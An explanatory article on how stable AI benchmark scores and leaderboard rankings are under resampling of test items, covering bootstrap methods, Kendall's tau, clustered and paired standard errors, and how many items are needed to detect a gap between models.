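# Stability of benchmark scores under resampling of test items, and its trade-off with ranking agreement

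## What a benchmark score samples

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by score. Organisations use leaderboards to choose a model, and researchers use them to claim a new best result, often on a slim lead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the top score rose 13 times during 2025. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) puts the median rise at 0.8 percentage points, which is four tasks.

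Those 500 tasks are a small selection from all the tasks that someone could have collected. Another selection would have given different scores and perhaps a different ranking. Analysts can estimate this variation by resampling. They repeatedly draw a random set of tasks from the ones the models have already attempted, recompute the scores, and look at the spread. A score or ranking that hardly changes between draws is stable. Benchmark designers can also select the tasks that make a ranking more stable, but the resulting ranking may differ from the original.

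### The response matrix

An item is a question or task together with its scoring rule. A response matrix has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 where the model got the item right and a 0 where it did not. A model's score is the mean of its row, and the ranking orders the models by score. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so entries can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the score is still the mean of the row.

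*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzes a real response matrix from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The matrix covers 29 models and 428 multiple-choice items, for 12,412 entries. The 90 missing entries were counted as wrong answers. The researchers started with 513 items and dropped the 85 that no model answered correctly. Dropping them raises every score by the same proportion, so the order of the models doesn't change. For example, a model with 107 right answers goes from 21 percent to 25 percent.

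Now take two invented models, X and Y, that answer the same 100 items. X is the larger model.

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X right** | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| **X wrong** | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

X scores 62 and Y scores 68. The 70 items on which both succeed or both fail add the same amount to each score, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30, of which Y got 18 right and X got 12. If the test had happened to contain four more items that only X gets right and four fewer that only Y gets right, X would lead by 66 to 64.

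*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of measures for judging benchmarks, builds in the expectation, which many evaluators would share, that larger models are stronger. It orders the models within a family by their number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and counts an inversion whenever the smaller model gets an item right and the larger one gets it wrong. If X and Y belonged to one family, the table would contain 18 inversions. We can't tell from the table whether those 18 items are bad or are evidence that Y is better.

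### These items, or items like these

Y did better than X on these 100 items, and we don't need to resample the items to establish that. Sometimes this result is all that anyone wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are public and a list of particular open problems such as P versus NP. A learner who can answer every published question is ready for the test, and a system that settles P versus NP has done so regardless of how it would do on other problems. Resampling is irrelevant in both cases because no wider pool of questions matters.

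Usually a reader wants to know how the models would do on items like those in the benchmark. To answer this, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population, and he treats the score as an estimate of the model's average over that population. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a 200-item coding benchmark as a single sample of all possible coding problems and notes that a different sample would put the models in a slightly different order.

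The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two quantities "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. It used these terms in *New Report*, which announced a longer statistical document in February 2026. NIST's statisticians estimated both for 22 models. The margins of uncertainty were wider for generalized accuracy because they had to allow for the choice of questions. As a result, two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as X and Y might. The width of the margins around 62 and 68 depends on their standard errors, the usual measure of how far an average strays by chance.

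The random draw is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, criticizes the common practice of building benchmarks from whatever items are available. "Items like these" therefore means items that the same collection process would have produced, and the phrase is only as clear as that process.

A published set of tasks can also change. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents (models that act in a series of steps) carry out tasks in a computer's command line. For version 4.0, released in 2026, its maintainers removed eight tasks and repaired 19. They removed two of the eight because every model of the latest generation solved them in all five attempts, and two others because solutions had become public. Models have to run the new version from scratch. For readers who care only about the exact tasks in version 3.0,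 scores on that version are now of historical interest. Readers interested in tasks of this kind can treat the two versions as two samples, though the second is hardly random because the maintainers chose which tasks to remove.

Resampling cannot show that a score of 430 out of 500 measures an ability such as reasoning or coding, though people often read scores that way. The *Validity* chapter describes a coding benchmark whose makers scraped its items from a popular tutorial site. The top models are those that had the site in their training data. The rankings barely change from one run to the next, but they reflect memory. Every resample would come from the same site, so resampling would show a very stable ranking and would not reveal the problem.

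### Items, answers and setup

Suppose someone evaluates X again next month and gets 59 instead of 62. The new test may contain different items. X may have given different answers to the same items. Or the evaluator may have changed the evaluation setup (the prompt format, the order of the answer options and the scoring method). These three causes need different remedies, and published error bars often cover only one or two of them.

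The choice of items alone can change which model ranks first on a benchmark. Xu and colleagues took the existing results of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, drew 268 tasks at random with replacement from the 500, and ranked the models again, repeating this 5,000 times. The two models that had tied for first place at 79.2 percent came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4 percent. Results vary more across draws of 268 tasks than they would across draws of 500, so these figures somewhat overstate how fragile the lead is on a test of the original size.

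Models' answers also vary between attempts, because most models pick each word partly at random. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, had four models from 2024 answer every question 50 times. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the best and worst single runs of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 8.3 points. They report a gap of 18.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. That is several times what chance in independent answers could plausibly produce at that model's accuracy, so something else probably contributed.

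Newer models have a milder form of the same weakness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when a model had to succeed on all four tries at each of four closely related questions. That drop comes from both the repetition and the small changes in the questions, so it is an upper limit on the effect of randomness in the answers alone.

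Miller shows how the choice of items and the randomness of answers both contribute to the variance of a score. If a model's chance of success varies evenly across items, from certain failure to certain success, and it answers each item once, a third of the variance in its score comes from which items are on the test and two thirds from randomness in its answers. Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes the two thirds, but the remaining third shrinks only with more items.

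The evaluation setup can matter more than either. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions and made each model always choose its most likely next word, which removed chance from the answers. He varied only the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method, in 26 combinations that he considers equally defensible. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31 to 89 percent depending on the combination. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one combination, although two of them did so only once each, by one item and by three.

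In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, differed by up to 21.7 points. The packages score different things. For instance, one compares the likelihood of whole answers, and another compares the likelihood of the letters A to D. The spread is therefore best read as a difference between three tests with the same name. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues gave every setup the same random sample of items, so that differences in score could not come from differences in the items.

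For agents, the setup includes the hardware. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the AI company Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allowances of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of tasks, but most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway. Much of the gain came from the model using heavy tools that a tight limit had ruled out.

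The subject here is the choice of items. Resampling the columns of a response matrix does not isolate it perfectly, because the matrix usually holds only one answer per model and item, so the resulting spread also includes the randomness of the answers. Resampling misses the effect of the setup, which is the same in every column. A ranking can therefore remain stable across thousands of resamples and still change when someone relabels the answer options.

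### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how similar two rankings are, and so of how far a ranking has moved. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, the rankings ABCD and ABDC order five of the six pairs of models the same way and differ only on CD, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. The share of pairs that agree is (tau + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.67 means that about five pairs in six agree, not two in three.

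*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, gives the same definition in the form that programs use. For each pair of models, the formula multiplies the sign of the score gap on one test by the sign of the gap on the other. The product is 1 if the tests agree on the pair, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if the models tie on either test. Tau is the average of these products over all pairs.

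Kendall's tau weights every pair of models equally, wherever the pair stands in the ranking. The ranking BACD, which changes the winner, has a tau of 0.67 with ABCD, and so does ABDC, which changes only the last two places. With many models, swapping the top two barely changes tau. On a leaderboard of 173 models, which has 14,878 pairs, the swap lowers tau from 1 to 0.9999.

### Stability and ranking agreement

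Tau can compare resampled rankings with each other or a ranking with a reference, and Qian and colleagues do both. Their Stability Score is the mean tau over all 4,950 pairs of 100 rankings, each from a random draw of items. It is high when the ranking depends little on which items are drawn. Ranking agreement is the tau between the ranking from a selected set of items and a reference ranking, usually that of the full benchmark. When Qian and colleagues cut their benchmarks to 35 percent of the items, ranking agreement with the full versions averaged 0.93 and the Stability Score averaged 0.69.

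Stability and ranking agreement can each occur without the other. Ranking models alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless to a buyer. Ten items might reproduce a full benchmark's ranking by luck, and the next ten might give a different one. In the example of X and Y, removing the 18 items that only Y got right leaves X ahead by 62 correct answers to 50. Practically every redraw of the remaining 82 items would put X first, so stability would be close to 1. Ranking agreement with the original test would be −1, because the order of the only pair has flipped.

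Someone choosing between X and Y from a leaderboard has reason to want both stability and ranking agreement. Without stability, the choice may depend on which 100 items the test happened to include. If ranking agreement is missing, the leaderboard can reverse the order found on the full benchmark it is named after, and the buyer can't tell from the scores. However, the full benchmark is an imperfect reference because it is also one draw of items. On SWE-bench Verified, a model other than the two joint leaders came first in about 40 percent of the draws, so a shorter test that ranks a different model first is not necessarily wrong.

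## Drawing repeated samples of items

The percentages for SWE-bench Verified came from a short loop that anyone with a response matrix can run without querying the models again.

1. Draw columns of the matrix at random. For a standard bootstrap, draw as many columns as the matrix has, and return each one to the pool before drawing the next.
2. Copy each drawn column whole, with every model's result on that item. An item drawn twice counts twice.
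3. Recompute every model's score and rank the models.
4. Store the scores and the ranking.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, usually thousands of times.
6. Summarize what you stored, for example as the standard deviation of each model's score or the share of draws in which each model came first.

With 100 items, a typical bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 of them and repeats some others two or three times. The bootstrap uses the test items as a substitute for the population they came from because they are the only evidence about it.

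The first step changes slightly when items carry different weights. The questions in SteuerEx, a benchmark on German tax law, are worth different numbers of points and total 1,035.5. *SteuerLLM* (2026) draws questions until their points reach that total, so every resampled test is worth the same.

Repeated sampling is mostly unnecessary for a single score. Miller notes that a standard formula gives the standard error of any average over many items, and Zhang and colleagues found that their own formula gave intervals similar to bootstrap intervals. Resampling is more useful for rankings, because a ranking depends on all the scores at once and has no comparably simple formula, although resampling can misjudge how stable a ranking is.

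### Why every model gets the same items

Suppose a leaderboard lists one model twice under two names, with identical answers and a score of 62 out of 100. If both entries are scored on the same drawn items, they tie in every draw, as they should. If each entry gets its own draw, one nearly always scores higher because its questions happened to be easier, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

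The same thing happens less visibly with different models. X and Y scored 62 and 68 and disagreed on 30 of their 100 items. X scores higher in about 12 percent of draws if both models are scored on the same drawn items, and in about 17 percent if items are drawn separately for each model.

Wang likens using separate draws to comparing one student's result on this year's exam with another's on last year's. In Wang's example, two training runs started from the same saved model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified during training. The better run's lead looked like noise with separate draws but was 1.7 standard errors with shared draws. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's result over five consecutive saved versions of the model.

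Shared draws can also test how robust a change in a ranking is. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, re-scored models with one standard pipeline and found 35 cases in which a model moved at least three places in a ranking. The auditors then drew questions 5,000 times, using the same ones for every model, and compared the ranking from each draw with the original ranking. Each of the 35 moves kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of the draws. The original ranking was fixed, so the test does not account for chance variation in that ranking.

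Keeping columns whole also matters when the question is about the items rather than any one model. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, ran eight models on 120 tasks to see whether success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers kept each task's eight outcomes together in every draw, and estimated that success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with an interval from 29 to 58. Drawing the 960 outcomes one by one would have counted each task's difficulty as eight separate pieces of evidence.

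### Bootstrap, subsample, split or leave out

The bootstrap estimates how much results would vary between tests of the same length as the original. Drawing fewer items with replacement, as Xu and colleagues did, estimates the variation for a shorter test.

Subsampling draws a fraction r of the items without replacement. It shows how well a shortened benchmark reproduces the full result. The answer depends heavily on r, simply because a large subsample contains nearly the whole benchmark. On average, a subsampled score differs from the full score by √((1 − r)/r) times as much as a bootstrapped score does. That factor is 1 when r is one half and 0 when r is 1, because every subsample is then the whole benchmark.

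*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) presents a benchmark of 899 items from many disciplines. It compares the order of the top ten models on the full set with their order on subsamples at three fractions of that set, using 1,000 subsamples at each fraction. The paper calls this procedure a bootstrap, but it is subsampling. The second column below gives the factor from the formula.

| Items drawn | Spread relative to a bootstrap | Mean tau with the full ranking | Draws in which the leader stayed first |
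|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 100% |

Some of the improvement down the table occurs simply because larger subsamples share more items with each other. The 90 percent row is therefore a poor guide to how much results would change with a fresh set of 899 items. The 50 percent row is the best guide of the three, since half-size subsamples vary about as much as full-size bootstrap samples.

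Papers don't always make clear whether they drew items with or without replacement. Qian and colleagues define their Stability Score using "bootstrap" draws of a fraction r of the items, but don't specify whether an item can appear twice in a draw. They report a score of 0.59 for full benchmarks. Drawing without replacement at r = 1 would have given a score of exactly 1, because every draw would contain the same items. So they either drew with replacement or drew fewer items than their definition implies.

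Another weakness of comparing a subsample with the full benchmark is that the full benchmark contains every item in the subsample. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding evidence about what benchmarks measure, also compares two independent subsamples of equal size, though these can still share items by chance.

To avoid overlap between samples, the analyst can split the items at random into two halves, rank the models on each, compare the two rankings, and repeat with new splits. The two halves differ about as much as two fresh tests of that length would. Because each half has fewer items, the comparison understates the stability of the full benchmark.

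Leaving out whole groups of items shows whether a result depends on one part of the benchmark. For example, SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from open-source projects such as django and matplotlib, so an analyst could remove each project's tasks in turn and rank the models again each time. This involves no randomness and gives only one result per group. It is most useful when a model's lead may come mostly from a few groups. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents tune the settings of machine learning programs, found that the choice of tasks made results especially uncertain for methods whose gains came from a few categories or tasks.

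### Items that belong together

The simple bootstrap draws each item independently. This is wrong for many benchmarks because of their structure, and there are two standard ways to correct it.

Stratified draws keep the mix of subjects fixed by sampling separately within each subject, taking as many items as the subject has. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) evaluates agents on three benchmarks weighted 65/113, 23/113 and 25/113, apparently by number of tasks, and draws tasks within each. Drawing all 113 tasks from a single pool would have given about 15 to 31 tasks from the second benchmark in most draws. If those tasks are harder than the rest, scores would have varied with the mix, even though a new edition of the test would have kept the mix constant.

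Stratified resampling makes benchmarks with many very small subjects look more stable than they are. A subject with one item contributes the same item to every draw and so adds no variation, and a subject with two items shows, on average, half the variance it should.

Cluster draws sample whole groups of similar items, such as several questions about one passage or several paraphrases of one question. Drawing similar items individually can understate the spread of scores. For example, if a 100-item test were expanded to 1,000 items by including ten copies of each item, it would contain no new information, but a simple bootstrap would show a spread about three times smaller.

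Standard errors can be much too small if they ignore groups of related items. Miller compared standard errors that allow for these groups with ones that don't. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times as large. The correction depends on how alike the results within each group are, so an analyst can't guess it from the test's format.

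Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a model's self-interest and had another model paraphrase each one six ways, but draws repeated samples from the 30 questions, not the 180 resulting prompts. The free library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reads a table with one line per item and model, and one of its functions draws whole clusters.

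A grouping, such as subject, should be treated as strata if a new version of the test would cover the same subjects, and as clusters if it would cover a new selection from many possible subjects. With clusters, some draws should miss some subjects. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software, treats apps as fixed and scenarios as random, so every draw includes every app but draws the scenarios within each one.

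### Several answers to each item

Resampling cannot separate the effect of the items from the randomness of the answers when each model has answered each item only once. For example, one model might always get the same 62 of 100 items right, while another has a 62 percent chance on every item and happened to get 62 right. Resampling the items gives both scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. But on a second attempt at the same test, the first model would score 62 again, while the second could easily score 57 or 67.

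*AgentHPOBench* therefore warns readers not to treat its intervals for agents that ran once as measures of uncertainty across repeated runs. *SEAL* (2026), a method that uses an AI judge to rank models on benchmarks that have become too easy, measured the two effects with separate tests. It ranked the models on random subsets of tasks, then repeated the entire evaluation several times on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The rankings from the repeated evaluations had a mean correlation of 0.97 and always put the same model first.

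Repeated answers to the same item also form clusters. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents in simulated workspaces, repeated attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48. With five attempts per task, drawing attempts individually would therefore understate the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. *ClawsBench* instead averaged the attempts at each task and drew whole tasks.

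Two-stage draws pick items first, then pick from the answers recorded for each item. Drawing one answer per item imitates a leaderboard that gives every model a single attempt. Keeping the items fixed and drawing only the answers measures the variation that comes from the answers alone. The computer-use method adds a middle stage that draws variations in the software environment, and its researchers stress that drawing only attempts greatly understates the uncertainty.

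Drawing items at random, and then drawing as many answers from each item as were recorded for it, will overstate the uncertainty in the average. The recorded item averages already contain some randomness from the answers, and the second draw adds more. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of success is uniformly distributed across items, two answers per item would make the interval about 12 percent too wide. Averaging each item's answers first and then resampling only the items avoids this.

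The order of the stages also matters when every run covers the same tasks. A suitable scheme draws the tasks once and uses that draw in every run. *GraSP* (2026), which presents a method for combining the skills of AI agents, instead draws three runs from the three available and then draws tasks separately within each. As a result, a hard task can appear twice in one run and not at all in the next, so part of the variation between tasks averages out and the interval is too narrow as a guide to new tasks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a similar nested scheme and acknowledges that it is not a full resample of the shared cases.

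Some evaluators also want to know how much of the variation comes from the items alone. This is hard to estimate from a few answers per item, because their average is still noisy. Wang tested the estimate on pairs of models with five answers per item. Without a correction for this noise, the estimate of the items' share was off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 items.

### How many draws are enough

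The number of draws in published work ranges from 100 (Qian and colleagues) to 200,000 (*Failure Recovery*). The number needed depends on the statistic being estimated. A hundred draws are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 7 percent. The ends of a 95 percent interval need more, because only two or three of 100 results lie beyond each end, compared with 250 of 10,000. To check whether the number of draws is sufficient, one can repeat the whole procedure with a different random seed and see whether any reported digit changes.

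The share of draws in which a model comes first also has simulation error. The two joint leaders on SWE-bench Verified differed by 1.5 percentage points in this share. Chance can easily produce a difference that size in Xu and colleagues' 5,000 draws, so it is no reason to prefer one of them.

An event that never occurs in the draws can still have a nonzero probability. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model when it acts as an agent, marks such results with an asterisk to show that they are based on only 5,000 draws. Zero occurrences in that many draws would be compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.06 percent. Chandrahas notes that tests of this kind cannot resolve a probability smaller than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of draws.

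Drawing more samples from the same items adds no evidence about the models. If an agent solves half of 113 tasks, its standard error is about 4.7 percentage points whether the analyst makes 1,000 draws or 200,000. The extra draws only estimate that error more precisely. Adding items reduces the error, but slowly. Kaplan notes that halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

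### When the score comes from a fitted model

Some scores are not averages, such as the "time horizon" reported by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers fit a curve relating success to task length, found where it crossed 50 percent, and used the resulting horizons to project when AI will handle month-long tasks. To see how much the projected date varied, they ran separate bootstraps over tasks, runs and models, with 10,000 resamples each.

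A different set of tasks would have given a different curve, so the analyst has to refit the curve on every draw to capture the uncertainty in its shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. For a model whose horizon falls in that range, a small change in success rates can move the horizon a long way. The 228 tasks also come from only 79 families with correlated results, which is a case for drawing families.

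In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the ability of 18 models and the difficulty of every item together, using benchmark results and scores that a separate model gives to open-ended answers. They drew 100 samples of items, stratified by source, and for each one rescaled the open-ended scores and refitted everything. They labelled repeated copies of an item separately so that the fit treated them as separate items. One fit takes 10 to 25 seconds, so 100 draws take about 17 to 42 minutes per subject area. The top three and bottom three models stayed within one place of their original rank. In the three areas that included benchmark results, models in the middle had intervals four to six places wide.

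## How much a score and a gap between two models move

### The standard error of one score

X got 62 of 100 items right. To see how far that score would stray with other items, start with a single item. Its entry in the response matrix is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. These average out to p(1 − p), which is the variance of one entry. If the items are independent, the variance of an average over n of them is n times smaller, and the standard error is its square root:

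SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 4.9 points for X and 4.7 for Y. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it runs from about 52 to 72 for X and from about 59 to 77 for Y.

The formula holds only for entries of 0 and 1. Entries with partial credit vary less than 0s and 1s with the same average. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also applied the formula to fractional scores, which made those intervals too wide. Dividing the variance of the actual entries by n corrects this.

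The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes averages over few items badly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals suit benchmarks with thousands of items but usually understate the uncertainty on small ones, often dramatically. Wang reads its results as showing that at 100 items the errors matter only in the tails. The problem is plainest for a perfect score. The formula gives a model with 100 out of 100 a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The Wilson interval, which contains the values of p compatible with the observed score, is about 96 to 100. For X it is 52 to 71, almost the same as before.

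### When items rise and fall together

Dividing by n assumes that the items are independent. In general, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs, which are zero when the items are independent. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions about it, so the covariances within a passage are positive, and the simple formula omits them.

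Miller's clustered standard error includes the covariances between items in the same cluster, which the simple standard error leaves out. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the formula multiplies the two entries' deviations from the model's score. The product is positive if the model got both items right or both wrong, and negative if it got only one right. The formula sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by n², adds the result to the simple variance and takes the square root.

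If every cluster has B items and any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(B − 1) and the standard error by the square root of that factor. Survey statisticians call the factor the design effect. It is 1 when ρ is 0 and rises to B when ρ is 1, where a whole cluster counts as one item. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to tests that contain several texts by each writer.

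Miller's measured corrections ranged from a factor of 1.10 to 3.05, and the design effect helps explain why. The values in the last column below are rough because they are calculated backwards from his ratios, assuming that all clusters are the same size.

| Benchmark | Average items per cluster | Clustered SE relative to simple SE | Correlation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
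| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has both the largest clusters and the most similar results within them.

The correction is also easy to overdo. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each of 118 diagnostic rules. It reports a correlation of 0.90 between questions on the same rule, a design effect of about 40, and an interval of ±7.5 points where the simple formula gives ±1.2. With right-or-wrong answers, a correlation that high would mean that a model got nearly all or nearly none of the questions right on almost every rule. But on average only 19 percent of rules had an accuracy below 10 or above 90 percent. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules was 0.22, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 and an interval of about ±4 points. Using the variance of a rule's average in place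 of the variance of a single question gives a correlation of about 0.90. The simple interval is still too narrow, by a factor of about three rather than six.

A regression with a separate term for each cluster is a common alternative to Miller's formula, but it can fail without warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) tried one on simulated data with weak clustering. The regression estimated the clustering at exactly zero, which made it equivalent to an analysis that ignores clusters. The paper then used Miller's formula and found clustered standard errors about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the simple ones in three simulated settings.

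A benchmark's format doesn't always show which items are clustered. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska et al., 2024) found correlated results across prompts, partly because some prompts were similar in meaning. Accounting for these correlations could change the order of models on major benchmarks.

### The gap between two models

Y leads X by 6 points. If the two had answered different sets of 100 items, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(4.9² + 4.7²), or 6.8 points. Because they answered the same items, the standard error is smaller.

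To calculate it, subtract X's entry from Y's on each item. The paired difference is 1 on the items that only Y gets right, −1 on those that only X gets right, and 0 on the rest. Call the first two shares b and c. The average difference is b − c, which is the gap. The average squared difference is b + c, because 1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

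paired SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With b at 0.18 and c at 0.12, the standard error of the gap is √((0.30 − 0.0036)/100), or 5.4 points. Dividing Y's 6-point lead by this standard error gives a z of 1.10. That is well below 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance, which two equally good models would exceed, in one direction or the other, about 5 percent of the time.

The 70 items that both models get right or both get wrong each contribute a difference of zero. Replacing the 20 that both fail with 20 that both solve would raise each score by 20 points without changing the gap, its standard error or z. Adding 100 more items on which the models agree would halve both the gap, to 3 points, and its standard error, leaving z at 1.10. Nearly all the evidence about which model is better comes from the 30 items on which they disagree, which split 18 to 12.

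McNemar's test, one of the options in Chandrahas's library, uses that 18-to-12 split directly. If X and Y were equally good, each of the 30 items would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 36 percent of the time.

Bootstrap resampling gives the same result. Y's lead varies around 6 points with a standard deviation of 5.4. Y leads in 84 percent of draws, ties in 4 percent and trails in 12 percent, so it leads in about 86 percent if ties count as half.

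Readers of a leaderboard rarely have the item-level results that b and c require. Miller points out that they can instead calculate the paired variance from the two standard errors and the correlation between the models' entries, as SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2 × correlation × SE_X × SE_Y. The correlation between X and Y is 0.35, which lowers the standard error of the gap from 6.7 to 5.4. Miller recommends that evaluators publish these correlations.

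If the items come in clusters, the cluster formula should be applied to the paired differences. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a test that treated 5,180 questions as independent put the top model 1.43 standard errors ahead of the runner-up. Treating each of 116 rules as one observation reduced the lead to 0.66 standard errors. This comparison doesn't use the doubtful correlation of 0.90, and it undercuts another analysis in the same paper, which drew questions one by one and found a distinguishable lead for the top model.

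### How many items a gap needs

Solving the formula for n gives the number of items at which a gap reaches a chosen z:

n = z²(b + c − gap²)/gap²

If two models disagree as often as X and Y, a measured gap of 6 points reaches a z of 1.96 with 1.96² × 0.2964/0.0036, or about 316 items. A test planned to detect a true gap of 6 points needs more items than that, because the measured gap will come out below 6 points, and so miss the threshold, about half the time. To detect the gap in 80 percent of tests, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which requires about 645 items. With only 100 items, it would have to be about 15 points to be detected that reliably.

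Small gaps take many items to detect because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A 3-point gap between models that disagree on 30 percent of items takes about 2,600 items. Miller's worked example for the same gap gives 969, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. His example assumes no randomness in the models' answers and a paired-difference variance of 1/9, compared with about 0.30 for X and Y. These assumptions suit tests that score the probability a model assigns to the right option, but they are optimistic for agents that pass or fail each task once.

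Sampling more answers per item can partly make up for having few items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the differences between items remain.

Wang's measurements suggest that averaging many answers per item helps more than one might expect. When two models are of similar strength, randomness in their answers usually adds more to the standard error of the gap than the choice of items does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it adds about twice as much. Wang also works through HumanEval, which has 164 items, for models that score about 50 percent. A gap must be about 12 points to be significant if the analyst uses one answer per item and ignores that both models answered the same items. Pairing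 the models' results item by item reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for leaderboards that publish only scores. When two models are close and each has answered every item once, the paired standard error of their gap is about √(p(1 − p)/n), the same as for one model's score. For X and Y the rule gives 4.8 instead of 5.4, which is somewhat low. On SWE-bench Verified, at a score of 79 percent, it gives a standard error of 1.8 points. A new record would therefore need a lead of about 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, to be significant, but the median rise in 2025 was four tasks.

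Even a very large benchmark can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each had a z slightly above 2 and would have been significant as a single comparison, but Chandrahas used a stricter threshold to limit false positives across all 36 pairs of models. He had only total scores, so he could not compare the models item by item. A paired test might well have separated some of these models.

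### When repeated runs vary more than expected

With one answer per item, the standard error of a score covers both the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. The standard deviation of scores across repeated runs on the same items should therefore be smaller than this standard error.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observed this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, although they present their results as a warning. They ran coding agents in 12 configurations, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.8 points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely next word did not remove the variation. For one agent, which solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average, the standard deviation was 1.5 points, while the formula gives 2.1. The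 warning still holds for gaps, because the difference between two single runs of that agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

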